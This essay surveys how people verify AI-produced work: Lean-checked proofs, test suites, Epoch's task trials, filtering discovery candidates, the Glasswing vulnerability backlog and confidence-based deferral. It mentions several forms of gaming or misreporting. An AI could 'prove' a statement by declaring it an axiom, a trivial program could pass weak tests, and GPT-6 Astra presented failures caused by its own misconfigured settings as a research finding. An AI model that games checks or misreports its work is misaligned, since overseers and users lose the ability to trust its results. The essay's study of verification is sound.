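Most theorems cannot be settled by one example. On 23 November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each released a proof of one such theorem, VP ≠ VNP, which covers every possible way of computing a quantity called the permanent. The permanent is computed from a square table of numbers, much like the determinant. For a table with rows (1, 2) and (3, 4), the determinant is 1 × 4 − 2 × 3 = −2, and the permanent is the same with a plus sign, 1 × 4 + 2 × 3 = 10. For larger tables, both are sums of an enormous number of products. The determinant has shortcuts that keep the number of additions and multiplications within a fixed power of the table's size, and VP ≠ VNP is the statement that the permanent has no such shortcuts.

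Leslie Valiant and other theorists had treated VP ≠ VNP as a simpler relative of P ≠ NP since the late 1970s. According to Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, Anthropic's proof shows that computing an n × n permanent takes at least exp(Ω((log n)^(4/3))) operations, and OpenAI's proof gives a similar bound with the exponent 5/4 instead of 4/3. (The Ω hides a constant factor.) Both bounds grow faster than any fixed power of n but slower than an exponential. Fortnow doesn't think the result brings P ≠ NP within reach, because algebraic calculations may be much weaker than general ones (*VP ≠ VNP*, 2026).

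No human mathematician had checked Anthropic's 70-page paper when the company released it (Faisal, 2026, *Claude Claims a Proof of VP ≠ VNP, Valiant's 47-Year-Old Conjecture*). A specialist might need weeks to check such a paper line by line. But the release also included about 73,000 lines of code for the proof checker Lean, so a computer could do the checking.

### What Lean guarantees

To use Lean, an author writes a theorem and its proof as code. Lean turns the proof into a long series of elementary steps, and a relatively small program called the kernel checks that each step follows from the rules of logic. Even if an AI used buggy tools to write a careless or deliberately deceptive proof, a false theorem could pass only if the kernel accepted an invalid step. Aaronson considers this well above the standard journals normally require.

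This kind of check used to take far too much work, because people had to translate the proof into code by hand. Hales (2026), in *What mathematicians should know about the Lean Theorem Prover*, puts the labour for one famous theorem, the Kepler conjecture on how densely spheres can be packed, at about 20 work-years. In September 2026 Anthropic announced that AI had produced a formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, 13 million lines long, in 11 days. AI has therefore partly created the asymmetry in mathematics, because a proof that was laborious to check becomes easy to check once an AI can write it in a form that a kernel can read.

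The kernel is still software, and Lean has had at least one "soundness bug", a fault that could let a false statement through. Running several kernels written by different people reduces this risk, since they are unlikely to share the same bug. Levent Alpöge's 17-million-line proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture closely tied to the distribution of prime numbers, was checked this way after its release on 20 November 2026. *Verification files for the Lean proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Sutherland, 2026) records that one independent kernel checked the full proof in under 28 minutes. Sutherland's checks also showed that the proof relied only on Lean's three standard axioms. The axiom check is needed because Lean lets an author declare new axioms, so an AI could "prove" any statement by declaring it an axiom.

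A day later, the Lean and Mathlib communities certified the proof in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Two of the checkers they used come with formal proofs that they can't accept a false proof, provided ordinary set theory is consistent. With that much checking, the remaining risk from the logic is tiny.

### What a person still has to read

A proof assistant's kernel cannot check whether the theorem in the code is the one the author meant. *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), on Kevin Buzzard's blog Xena, has a good example. According to Fermat's Last Theorem, no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is at least 3. The obvious translation into Lean compiles, but it is false because it covers all of Lean's natural numbers, which include zero, and 0³ + 0³ = 0³.

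This slip is harmless because nobody can prove a false statement, but slips that make a statement too easy to prove are dangerous. If a theorem begins "for every whole number between 0 and 1", excluding the ends, it is true whatever comes next because there are no such numbers, and the kernel will accept a one-line proof. A milder version is common. OpenAI published 722 mathematics papers in October 2026, and according to the Xena post, 290 theorems came with Lean code. For about 38 of them (13%), the code doesn't state the paper's main theorem. One paper proves a conjecture in algebra that had been open since 1960, but its code covers only a corollary. OpenAI never claimed otherwise, and the main theorems may well be right. But a reader who saw "checked in Lean" and looked no further would have wrongly thought that the kernel had checked them.

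Reading the statement usually takes much less time than reading the proof, though how much less depends on the definitions. The statement of the Riemann hypothesis was easy to check because it was already in Mathlib, a library that experts have vetted, and the communities used two separate programs to confirm that Alpöge had proved exactly that statement. The classification of finite simple groups, a catalogue of the basic building blocks of symmetry, is much harder to check. The AI company Axiom announced a formal proof whose statement depends on about 5,600 lines of definitions written by an AI, and according to the Xena post, nobody is known to have carefully checked the hardest of them. The post calls the existence of the proof by far the strongest evidence that the statement is right. This is reasonable, since most mistakes in a definition would make such an intricate theorem false and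 therefore impossible to prove, but the proof is weaker evidence against a mistake that makes the theorem easier.

In mathematics, then, most of the effort in checking a proof goes into having an expert read the statement and its definitions. A program checks the rest and catches close to 100% of errors, though it sometimes needs a powerful computer. Compiling the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, for example, took one with 96 processor cores and 500 gigabytes of memory.

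### Software: tests check what they specify

Programmers can check code with automated tests, which run a program on chosen inputs and compare its output with what it should be. A test suite may take seconds to run on code that took days to write. But tests are usually a much looser specification than a theorem. If the tests for a sorting program check only that its output is in order, a program that always returns an empty list will pass. Requiring the output to contain the same items as the input fixes this, but the tests still don't check whether the program is fast enough, whether it is secure or whether anyone else can maintain it.

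Tests can also be too strict. SWE-bench Verified, for years the standard benchmark for AI coding, has 500 real problem reports from open-source projects. A model changes the project's code, and tests check whether the problem is fixed. OpenAI abandoned the benchmark in February 2026 for two reasons, which Epoch AI summarises in *SWE-bench Verified* (2026). Models had been trained on some of the problems, and many of the tests that OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A test might do this by requiring a function name that isn't in the problem report. These false alarms make models look worse than they are, while training on the problems makes them look better. A score with both faults is a poor guide to the error rate on new work.

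FrontierCode 2.0, which the coding company Cognition launched in October 2026, grades AI-written changes on whether the project's maintainer would merge them (accept them into the shared code). This standard is closer to what a software project wants. Claude Fable 5.2 scored 49.1%, the best result in the comparison in Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). At that rate, if a maintainer starts again after every rejection, delegation saves time only if reviewing a change takes less than about half as long as writing it. Reviewing is probably that quick for most changes. But a team that merges changes because they pass tests is using a different standard, and it should find out how often its own maintainers would have rejected those changes.

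### Work that takes an expert to judge

Much professional work has nothing like a kernel or a test suite. Epoch AI gave AI models some of its own tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles, and graded the results by the standard it applies to employees. In October 2026 it tested six models on 11 tasks (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, *The Epoch Brief*). Each task had a rubric listing what good work should do, and a score of 100% would mean that Epoch could happily automate the task. The best models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65% (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026, *We tried to automate Epoch*).

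In November Hong repeated the exercise with six models, including two new releases, and graded their work by hand. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% and Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82%, but no model met the employee standard on any task. Two Claude models matched a contractor at analysing a data centre. On research tasks, models tended to reuse existing ideas, settle for their first attempt and miss the key findings. The two leading models score about the same on Epoch's index of standard benchmarks, so these easily graded tests had not shown the 17-point gap between them.

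Epoch would not have accepted any of the models' work on these tasks from an employee without changes, so by that standard the success rate was zero, not 82%. The models save time only if an expert can find and fix the faults faster than doing the work. Hong and colleagues describe one fault that would be hard to find. In a pilot experiment, GPT-6 Astra gave the models it was testing too small an allowance of text, so 22% of the runs couldn't return an answer. It then reported these failures as a key finding about what the models could do. The result would look plausible, even interesting, to someone who read only the write-up. To catch the mistake, a reviewer would have to look at the raw output or the settings, and checking every step of an experiment like this takes an expert much of the work of running it.

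Some of Epoch's work was easy to hand over. Hong and colleagues dropped a basic chart-making task from the test because Fable 5.1 usually produced an acceptable chart at the first attempt, and Epoch now partly automates that step. On a harder design task, the same model produced a cluttered graph despite having many examples of Epoch's style. A designer would notice the clutter at once, so this work was also easy to check, but the AI wasn't good enough to do it. Expert work can fail either premise 1 or premise 4, and each failure calls for a different response. A better model would be enough to fix the graph, while the faulty experiment also needs a better way to check the result.

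These tasks come from one small organisation, Epoch, which wrote the rubrics and did the grading itself. Epoch studies AI and may be stricter than most employers. Still, Hong and colleagues report that models do better on clearly defined tasks than on open-ended ones, as one would expect if AI improves fastest where success is easy to measure.

### How general is the asymmetry?

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law* (2025), the AI researcher Jason Wei proposed that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will eventually do every task that is possible to solve and easy to verify. The reasoning is that developers train models by letting them attempt a task many times and rewarding the attempts that score well, which requires a way to score them. Wei lists five properties that make a task suitable for this training: people agree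 on what a good solution is, a solution can be checked quickly, many solutions can be checked at once, the check closely tracks real quality, and it can rank solutions rather than just pass or fail them.

In *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General* (2022), John Wentworth, who works on the theory of AI alignment, had already disputed the broader claim that checking is generally easier than doing. Wentworth argued that people get this impression from thinking a lot about P and NP. But NP contains only problems whose solutions are easy to check, so it doesn't show that checking is easier for problems in general. Wentworth's counterexample is the task of writing a program that halts, meaning one that eventually stops running. Writing one is easy, but Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no method can decide, for every program, whether it halts.

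Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied that most people's intuition comes from everyday life and has little to do with NP. Reviewing a paper is easier than writing one, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it. He also thought that the halting example showed only that borderline cases are hard to judge. If the task is to make a pile of sand more than six feet tall, a builder can make it twelve feet tall, but a checker needs precise instruments if the pile is only a sixteenth of an inch over six feet.

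The sand pile suggests a way around Wentworth's example, because a checker doesn't have to accept borderline cases. Someone who needs a program that halts can demand a proof along with it and reject any program that comes without one. This check never accepts a program that runs forever, but it rejects many that would halt. That matters little if the AI can easily write another. Lean works this way, and interactive proofs and debate between AIs extend the idea. So whoever sets a task can often make it easier to check by asking for evidence as well as an answer.

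Wentworth's objection is stronger where nobody knows what evidence to ask for. Wentworth argued in *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024) that ordinary products such as chairs and monitors are full of flaws that buyers failed to notice, despite having every reason to look. Epoch's faulty experiment is similar, because a report can be useful in every way its reader thinks to check and still be wrong. Christiano's examples show that people can often recognise good work with little effort, which is enough for choosing software. They are weaker support for relying on a research result, where one hidden flaw can reverse the conclusion.

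Wei and Wentworth disagree less than their titles suggest. Wei also says that some work takes longer to check than to produce, such as an essay full of plausible factual claims. Verifier's law predicts which tasks AI will learn, not how many tasks are easy to verify, and the rapid progress in mathematics fits that prediction well.

The law means that a check can stop catching an AI's errors once the AI has been trained to pass it. Suppose that an AI gets 20% of programming tasks wrong and a test suite catches 90% of the errors, so 2% of all tasks end with a bad program that passes. If developers now train the AI against the same tests until it never fails them, the error rate may fall to 2%. That is a big improvement, but the tests miss all the remaining errors, so their detection rate has fallen from 90% to zero although nobody changed them. Users who run the tests again learn nothing new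 from a perfect score, so they need a check that the AI wasn't trained on.

### Write the conditions down first

A simple test before delegating a task is whether the conditions for success can be written down before anyone sees the work. For Cole's factors, the conditions fit in one line, and for a theorem, they are the formal statement. For a research article, they are at best a partial list. If people can say only that they'll know good work when they see it, an expert will have to look at everything.

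Writing the conditions down isn't quite enough. Epoch listed what it wanted in rubrics, but grading the results still took a knowledgeable person. The conditions should also be ones that a program, or a person who couldn't have done the task, can apply. It helps to imagine the easiest result to produce that would satisfy them. If an empty list would pass, as in the sorting example, a condition is missing.

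Most tasks pass the test in some parts and fail it in others. A program can check parts of the lawyer's list of cases, but the rest takes a lawyer. Epoch could also have specified part of its pilot experiment beforehand. A rule against interpreting the results if more than 1% of runs return no answer would have stopped GPT-6 Astra's false finding, and a program could have applied it in less than a second.

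## Discovery: which of many AI results to check

An AI can attempt hundreds of open mathematical problems in a week. Most of its answers will be wrong, and the few experts who can judge them have time to read only some. In many discovery tasks, candidates are likewise easy to produce but rarely good, and there are too few experts to check them all. The break-even rule treats each check separately, but here checking one candidate leaves less time for the others. So somebody has to decide which candidates to check, in what order, and when to stop.

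### Filters and base rates

Suppose an AI produces 1,000 candidates, of which 5% are right. An expert who checks them all will confirm 50, or one for every 20 checks. The expert could first use a filter, which is a quick and imperfect check, such as having a second AI model read every candidate. Suppose this filter passes 90% of the right candidates and 10% of the wrong ones.

| | Right | Wrong | Total | Checks per find |
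|---|---|---|---|---|
| All candidates | 50 | 950 | 1,000 | 20 |
| Passed by the filter | 45 | 95 | 140 | 3.1 |
| Rejected by the filter | 5 | 855 | 860 | 172 |

The filter reduces the work from 20 checks per find to about three, but it loses five finds.

It's easy to assume that 90% of the candidates that pass will be right. The real figure is 32%, because the wrong candidates outnumber the right ones so heavily to begin with. The share of candidates that are right before any filtering is the *base rate*. A filter multiplies the odds by a fixed factor:

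odds after = odds before × (share of right ones passed / share of wrong ones passed)

In the example, the filter raises the odds that a candidate is right from 1:19 to 9:19. If only one candidate in 1,000 were right, the same filter would raise the odds from 1:999 to 9:999, and the expert would have to check an average of 112 candidates to find each right one.

When right candidates are rare, letting fewer wrong ones through saves the expert the most time. Passing 1% of the wrong candidates instead of 10% would reduce the work to 1.2 checks per find. Passing every right candidate instead of 90% would recover the five lost finds but barely reduce the work, to 2.9 checks per find.

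Whether the five lost finds matter depends on how much the expert can check. The filter saves 860 checks, or 172 for each find it loses, so an expert with unlimited time should skip the filter if a find is worth more than 172 checks. But an expert with time for only 140 checks would confirm 45 finds with the filter and about seven without it. The filter comes out ahead whenever there is time for fewer than 900 checks. (This treats all finds as equally valuable. A filter that rejects anything unusual might lose the five best.)

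Producing more candidates doesn't help this expert. If the AI generates 2,000, 280 pass the filter, but the expert still has time to check only 140 and still confirms 45. Halving the time per check would let the expert check all 280 and double the finds to 90. A second filter, just as good and with independent errors, would leave about 50 of the original 1,000 candidates, 81% of them right. If the second filter made the same mistakes as the first, as may happen when one AI model checks another, it would add nothing.

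### Which candidate to check next

If every true result counts, a candidate is worth checking when its chance of being right, multiplied by its value, exceeds the cost of the check:

p × V > c

With V = $1,000 and c = $100, an unfiltered candidate isn't worth checking, because 5% of $1,000 is only $50. A candidate that passes the filter is worth $321 and should be checked, while one that fails is worth about $6. If there isn't time to check every candidate that qualifies, the expert should start with those that have the highest p × V per hour of checking. A 60% chance of a $1,000 find that takes an hour to check comes before a 30% chance of a $10,000 find that takes ten hours.

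The rule changes if only the best find will be used. The economist Martin Weitzman (1979), in *Optimal Search for the Best Alternative*, solved this problem. Suppose somebody already has a find worth z. Testing another candidate costs c and, with probability p, improves the result by V − z. The test is worthwhile if p(V − z) > c, which is the same as

z < V − c/p

The right-hand side is the candidate's *reservation value*. Weitzman's rule is to test candidates from the highest reservation value down, and to stop once the best find so far is worth more than the next candidate's reservation value.

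Say that an AI suggests three ways to reduce a company's computing bill. They are incompatible, so the company can adopt only one.

| Change | Chance it works | Saving if it works | Cost of test | Reservation value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compression | 20% | $120,000 | $6,000 | $90,000 |
| Caching | 80% | $50,000 | $4,000 | $45,000 |
| Scheduling | 50% | $60,000 | $10,000 | $40,000 |

The company should test compression first, although it is the least likely to work and has the lowest expected gain by itself. If it works, the company has $120,000 and stops, because that is more than $45,000. If it fails, the company tests caching, and tests scheduling only if caching fails too. This plan earns $50,000 on average after testing costs, compared with $44,000 for testing all three and adopting the best. Starting with caching and stopping if it works earns $42,800 at most, because the company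 then usually misses the chance of a much larger saving.

If the changes were compatible, their savings would add up, and the company should test all three, since each has an expected saving greater than the cost of its test.

In some searches, any success is as good as any other. For example, one correct proof of a theorem is usually enough. The rule then simplifies to testing the candidates with the highest p/c first, stopping at the first success, and giving up when V is less than c/p.

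Weitzman's rule assumes that the candidates are independent, but an AI's attempts at one problem often fail for the same reason. Suppose that the AI can't solve half of all problems, and that 5% of its attempts at the others succeed. After 45 failed attempts at a problem, the chance that the AI can solve it has fallen from 50% to 9%, and the chance that its next attempt succeeds has fallen from 2.5% to about 0.5%. Someone who still assumed 2.5% would keep checking for too long.

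The rule also assumes that a candidate can't be used without testing. If adopting a useless change does no harm, the company should adopt the scheduling change untested once the other two have failed, because it is the only option left and the test would waste $10,000. *Pandora Box Problem with Nonobligatory Inspection* (2022) studies searches that allow untested candidates to be used. No simple ranking is always best for these searches, but the better of two simple plans gets at least half of the best possible payoff. One plan is to follow Weitzman's rule, and the other is to take the candidate with the highest expected value without testing anything.

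### 700 open problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős left more than a thousand problems, which Thomas Bloom catalogues on a website. *Semi-Autonomous Mathematics Discovery with Gemini* (Feng, Trinh and colleagues, 2026) describes Google DeepMind's test of an AI agent called Aletheia on the 700 problems that the site listed as open in December 2025. The agent includes a filter that checks arguments written in ordinary language, and 212 answers passed it. Mathematicians, most of them not specialists in the relevant areas, quickly narrowed these to 27, which specialists then examined closely. Twelve of the 212 were too ambiguous to grade. The other 200 were graded as follows.

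| Grade | Answers |
|---|---|
| Wrong | 137 |
| Correct, but beside the point | 50 |
| Correct, but already in the literature | 9 |
| Correct and apparently new | 4 |

About 32% of the graded answers were correct, which happens to match the worked example. But only 6.5% correctly answered the question Erdős meant to ask, and only 2% were new, so the team graded 50 answers for each new one. Two of the four new answers solved only part of a problem. Feng and colleagues judge that none of the four would make a research paper by itself, and that some are at the level of student exercises. The team didn't have enough experts to grade all 700 answers, so nobody knows how many of the 488 answers the filter rejected were good.

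Most of the 50 answers that were beside the point came from misreadings. Some problems had lost a condition in transcription, and Erdős had misstated at least one. More often, a technical term had several meanings and the agent chose the wrong one, because nobody had given it the conventions explained on Bloom's site. Supplying them would have taken little effort and could have raised the base rate before checking began.

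The slowest step was finding out whether a correct answer was already known and whether it addressed the intended problem. At one point the team had nine apparently new solutions. That number fell to four as people found earlier solutions, some of which were found only after the paper first appeared. *From Solvers to Research* (2026), a survey of AI in mathematics, still gives an older count of five new solutions and eight known ones.

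When a candidate has to pass several checks, their order affects the total time. If the results of the checks are independent, it is quickest to start with the check that takes the least time per candidate rejected. Suppose one check takes an hour and rejects half of the candidates, and another takes three hours and rejects 90%. Checking a candidate takes 2.5 hours on average if the one-hour check comes first, and 3.1 hours if the three-hour check does. For the Erdős problems, a quick look for obvious misreadings might therefore belong before the proof check, even though a full literature search belongs after it.

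A formal proof checker could have caught the 137 wrong answers, but not the 59 that were beside the point or already known. If the agent had to write its proofs in Lean, nobody would have to read the failed ones, so a low success rate would use up computing time but very little of the experts' time. But Feng and colleagues note that only a tiny part of the research literature exists in Lean, so the agent would have fewer known results to build on.

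### A backlog of software flaws

Most of the software flaws that Anthropic's models report seem to be real, but the checkers can't keep up with the reports. In April 2026 the company launched Project Glasswing, which gives outside organisations access to its Mythos model to look for vulnerabilities (flaws that an attacker could exploit). Anthropic also searches open-source software itself and reports what it finds to each project's maintainers. Anthropic's public dashboard (Anthropic, 2026) had these figures for 2 November.

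| Stage | Findings |
|---|---|
| Candidates found by AI | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real | 6,009 |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 |
| Acknowledged by maintainers | 3,635 |
| Patched | 629 |

The 5,087 reports include 3,225 that went to maintainers without the outside review. Anthropic also keeps a public ledger of each finding it has reported or plans to report. Patrick Garrity of the security firm VulnCheck counted 7,349 entries in it, according to *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026). Maintainers had fixed 217 and received reports of 4,866 more. Another 193 were waiting for Anthropic to report them, 1,654 were duplicates, and Anthropic had withdrawn 419. The dashboard's count of patches is nearly three times the ledger's count of fixes, so the true number is uncertain, but both counts are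 small.

The reviewers confirmed 94.2% of the findings they looked at. At that rate, they have to review about 17 to spare the maintainers one false report. That would be a poor use of their time if they did nothing else, but they also reproduce each flaw, judge its severity and write the report. The unreviewed findings may be much worse, though. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used data-transfer tool curl, received 45 reports and had analysed 34 of them by early November. Of those, 19 (56%) weren't vulnerabilities and six were confirmed but minor. If 56% of reports are false, it would take fewer than two reviews, on average, to spare a maintainer one false report.

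One project can't establish the overall rate, but the 94.2% shouldn't be applied to every finding, because Anthropic prioritises the most severe ones for review and the reviewed findings therefore aren't a random sample. Before sending a project hundreds of unreviewed reports, Anthropic could have experts review a random 20 of them. That would easily distinguish a project where 6% of reports are false from one where half are.

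The 94.2% also includes duplicates and real bugs that the maintainers are unlikely to fix, according to Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026). Severity is harder to judge than whether a flaw exists. In Anthropic's *glasswing initial update*, reviewers had assessed 1,752 findings that the AI rated high or critical. They confirmed 90.6% as real, but only 62.4% as high or critical. The AI's severity rating is still useful for deciding what to review first, since it takes only 1.6 reviews on average to confirm one serious flaw. Looking for duplicates before review would also save effort, because they made up nearly a quarter of the ledger's entries.

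VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) notes that Anthropic added nearly 12,000 findings between early September and November, while the ledger recorded just 15 more fixes. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, compared these criticisms with Anthropic's figures and thought only some were justified. The ledger leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco fix in their own products, and patches take time. The numbers are evidence less of poor findings than of AI finding flaws faster than people can review and repair them. On 8 October Anthropic had about 29,000 candidates and had reviewed around 6,000. By 2 November it had roughly 9,000 more candidates but had reviewed only a few hundred more.

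While a finding waits in the queue, an attacker may discover the same flaw, or a maintainer may fix it and make the review pointless. In October Anthropic launched a scanner that lets maintainers request findings and check them themselves. This shortens Anthropic's queue by moving the work to the maintainers. It could also reduce the total effort if people who know the code can check a report much faster than an outside firm. But if a project can fix only ten flaws a month, confirming a hundred makes it no safer that month than confirming ten, unless the extra checks turn up more serious flaws to fix first.

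### A model of the widening gap

*Some Simple Economics of AGI*, by Catalini, Hui and Wu, argues that the whole economy is heading for a backlog like this. Its model ranks all tasks from i = 0, the easiest to automate, to i = 1, the hardest. Each task has two costs:

cost to automate = i / K

cost to verify = w × t / S

K is computing power combined with the knowledge AI can draw on, w is a human expert's wage, t is the delay before the truth about a result comes out, and S is the experts' stock of experience. Firms automate a task if automating it costs less than w. They can afford to verify the result if verifying it costs less than their budget for verification.

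The automated share of tasks is w × K, so it rises with K until it reaches 100%. Growth in K does not change the cost to verify. Suppose w = 1 and firms can afford to verify 40% of tasks, spread evenly along the scale.

| K | Tasks automated | Gap between automated and verifiable shares | Automated but too costly to verify |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 30% | −10 points | 18% |
| 0.6 | 60% | 20 points | 36% |
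| 1.2 | 100% | 60 points | 60% |

Catalini, Hui and Wu call the difference between the two shares the "measurability gap". They say the danger comes from tasks in the last column, which they call the "Runaway Risk Zone", because firms have a reason to use AI's work on these tasks without checking it. In the top row, 18% of tasks are already in this zone, although the gap is still negative.

In the model, automation also raises the cost to verify. Experts gain experience, S, through routine work and practice, and lose a fraction d of it each year, so S settles at (routine work + practice)/d. If automation cuts routine work from 60% to 20% of people's time and practice stays at 10%, S falls from 0.7/d to 0.3/d, and the cost to verify rises 2.3-fold. The paper calls this the "Missing Junior Loop" because junior staff used to learn from the routine work that disappears.

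The paper estimates none of this from data. The parameters in its graphs are illustrative, and it only sketches how the market for verification would work. It takes the wage, the budget and the growth of K as given. The cost formula is also questionable, because it makes the cost to verify proportional to t. A flaw in a bridge might take decades to show, but another engineer can check the calculations in days. The paper includes the delay on the grounds that whoever approves a result is responsible for it until the truth comes out, which seems to fit venture capital better than engineering. Clark (2026), in *Import AI 447*, called the paper fun, but suspected that the theory sections were there more for show than to support the argument. The model sets out clearly how a gap could widen, but it is not independent evidence for its main prediction, which follows almost directly from the assumption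 that the cost to automate falls while human verification stays slow and expensive.

One objection to that assumption is that AI also makes checking cheaper. The model has a version in which firms use AI to verify results, at a cost that falls as K grows, and in theory this closes the gap. Catalini, Hui and Wu reply that an AI checker will miss the same errors as the AI whose work it checks, but they assume a large penalty for this instead of measuring it.

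Mathematics is the best place to test the objection, because computers can check the logic of a formal proof with almost no human effort. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *Verification abundance, adjudication scarcity*, measured the code for ten results that OpenAI released in August 2026. The proofs were 379 times as long as the statements that a person still has to read, but those statements introduced 218 definitions of their own. AI had removed most of the checking, but the rest needed the scarcest experts, and four weeks after the release mathematicians still couldn't agree whether one of the ten, a claimed counterexample to Connes's rigidity conjecture, proved what it was supposed to.

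Kallel and El Louadi argue that no machine can take over this last part. To compare a formal statement with an informal question, a machine needs a formal version of the question, and then somebody has to judge whether that version is faithful. This is a good argument that a person has to make the final judgment, but the judgment may be quick and reliable when the statements are simple. *OEIS Open* (2026), a benchmark of conjectures about number sequences, reports that people reviewed all 44 conjectures settled by an earlier AI system and found no misstatements.

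Suppose a field's specialists have 200 hours a month for such reviews, and each review takes 20 hours. They can then approve ten results a month, even if the AI proves a thousand. Tools that cut each review to five hours would raise this to 40.

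## Sorting cases by the AI's confidence

A decision task needs a verdict on every case, unlike a search for proofs, where an expert can leave poor candidates unread. An organisation can still choose who gives each verdict. The law firm's break-even table used one error rate for all questions, but if the AI's confidence separates easy questions from hard ones, the firm can choose a different arrangement for each group.

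Suppose the AI answers 1,000 research questions and gets 5% of them wrong. On 900 of the questions, it reports 99% confidence and is wrong 1% of the time. On the other 100, it reports 59% confidence and is wrong 41% of the time. As before, a wrong answer costs $2,000 and a lawyer's own answer costs $160, including the expected loss from the lawyer's mistakes.

| Arrangement | Cost for 1,000 questions |
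|---|---|
| A lawyer answers everything | $160,000 |
| The AI answers everything, and nobody checks | $100,000 |
| The AI answers everything, and a lawyer checks everything | $59,000 |
| The AI answers the 900, and a lawyer answers the 100 | $34,000 |

The cheapest arrangement is *selective automation*, in which the AI decides the cases where it is confident and people decide the rest. The savings come from differences in the AI's confidence between cases. Checking every answer suits neither group of questions, although it looks best at the average error rate. At a 1% error rate, the check costs more than it saves, and at 41% the lawyer does better to start from scratch.

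### Chow's rule

Engineers studied this choice in pattern recognition, where a machine that reads printed characters can pass a smudged one to a person instead of guessing. *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff* (1970), by C. K. Chow, gives the best rule for deciding which cases to pass to a person.

Let x be the AI's probability that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes. The AI's best verdict is the more likely answer, which is right with probability max(x, 1 − x), the larger of the two. Deciding automatically therefore has an expected loss of (1 − max(x, 1 − x)) × L. If referring the case to a person costs r, the AI should decide when

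(1 − max(x, 1 − x)) × L < r

which is the same as max(x, 1 − x) > 1 − r/L. For the law firm, r/L is 160/2,000, or 8%, so the AI should answer when its confidence is above 92%. If a wrong answer cost only $300, the firm should never refer a yes-or-no question, because even a coin toss would lose just $150 on average.

A false yes and a false no often cost different amounts, in which case each verdict needs its own threshold. Suppose the AI has to say whether an old ruling is still good law, and that a false yes costs $2,000, a false no costs $400, and a lawyer's review costs $160. If x is the AI's probability that the ruling is still good law, the AI should say yes when (1 − x) × 2,000 < 160, or x is above 92%, and no when x × 400 < 160, or x is below 40%. The lawyer gets everything in between. At x = 35%, the AI says no although it will be wrong about a third of the time, because the expected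 loss of $140 is less than the cost of a review.

Chow also showed how to work out the error rate from the number of referrals. Suppose the firm lowers the highest acceptable chance of error from 8% to 4%, and this sends another 50 questions to the lawyer. The AI's answer to each had a 4% to 8% chance of being wrong, so the change removes two to four of the AI's errors. The firm can calculate this without knowing the right answers, provided the AI's probabilities are calibrated.

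### When the person finds some cases hard too

Chow's rule applies the same penalty to every referral, but people are also better at some cases than others. In *Predict Responsibly* (2017), Madras and colleagues proposed "learning to defer", in which an AI is trained to account for the strengths and weaknesses of whoever receives the referred cases. They simulated decision-makers who were inconsistent, were biased, or had information the AI lacked. An AI trained this way could make the whole system more accurate and fairer than one that used only its own confidence.

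A common version of the cost, which *Realizable H-Consistent and Bayes-Consistent Loss Functions for Learning to Defer* (2024) sets out, has one part for the expert's error and another for consulting the expert. In the law firm's terms, a referral costs L times the lawyer's chance of error on this question, plus $100 of the lawyer's time. The firm should refer the question when

AI's chance of error − lawyer's chance of error > 100/L

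With L = $2,000, the lawyer has to be at least five percentage points more reliable than the AI on the question at hand.

| Question | AI's chance of error | Lawyer's chance of error | Who should answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine point in the lawyer's own field | 6% | 0.5% | Lawyer |
| Unusual point in the lawyer's own field | 20% | 3% | Lawyer |
| Foreign law | 20% | 25% | AI |

Chow's rule, with its single threshold of 8%, would give the routine question to the AI and the foreign one to the lawyer, and both choices would be wrong. The foreign question needs a specialist. *Mastering Multiple-Expert Routing* (2025) covers systems that choose among several experts with different costs.

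A system can learn a rule for when to defer to an expert from past cases that have both the right answer and the expert's answer. In *Consistent Estimators for Learning to Defer to an Expert* (2020), Mozannar and Sontag train one part of a system to answer and another to decide when to defer. Training can treat "defer" as one more possible answer, which counts as correct when the expert was right. The number of mistakes the system and expert make together is hard to minimise directly, so Mozannar and Sontag devised a smoother measure and proved that, with enough data, minimising it leads to the best rule.

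The expert's record is a weak point because it shows only how the expert did under the old arrangement, and people may behave differently once an AI takes the easy cases or shows them its opinion. *Who Should Do What?*, a 2025 paper, models a person whose effort depends on the AI's accuracy, but it tests the idea only in numerical experiments. In *Designing Human-AI Collaboration*, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2025) measured people's responses directly, then tested whether those measurements could predict how other arrangements would perform.

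### Measuring what people add

Agarwal and colleagues, who revised their paper in August 2026, summarise human performance in one curve. V(x) is the probability that a person classifies a case correctly after seeing a calibrated AI probability of x. The AI alone would be right with probability max(x, 1 − x), so the rule for the most accurate verdicts is to automate when

V(x) < max(x, 1 − x)

A person who weighed all the evidence correctly would never meet this condition, because they would accept the AI's verdict unless they had a good reason not to. Automation therefore improves accuracy only where people overrule the AI too often.

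The experiment used statements based on Wikipedia and labelled true or false in FEVEROUS, a public database. After removing unsuitable ones, Agarwal and colleagues had 41,969 statements, of which 65.4% were true. They had OpenAI's GPT-4o, a leading model in mid-2024, estimate the probability that each statement was true without internet access. The participants were American adults recruited online, who could search the web. They earned 35 cents for each right answer, and greater accuracy gave them a better chance of winning a further $20.

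In July 2024, 1,501 people judged 30 statements each, with the AI's probability on the screen. On average, they were right 73.5% of the time, almost the same as the AI's 73.3%, but the results differed greatly between cases.

| AI's probability that the statement is true | Accuracy of the AI's verdict | Accuracy of people who see the probability |
|---|---|---|
| 24% | 76% | 73% |
| 50% | 50% | 62% |
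| 57% | 57% | 64% |
| 81% | 81% | 79% |

People did better than the AI when the probability it gave was between 33% and 69%, and worse outside that range. So the AI should decide the cases outside the range and leave the rest to people.

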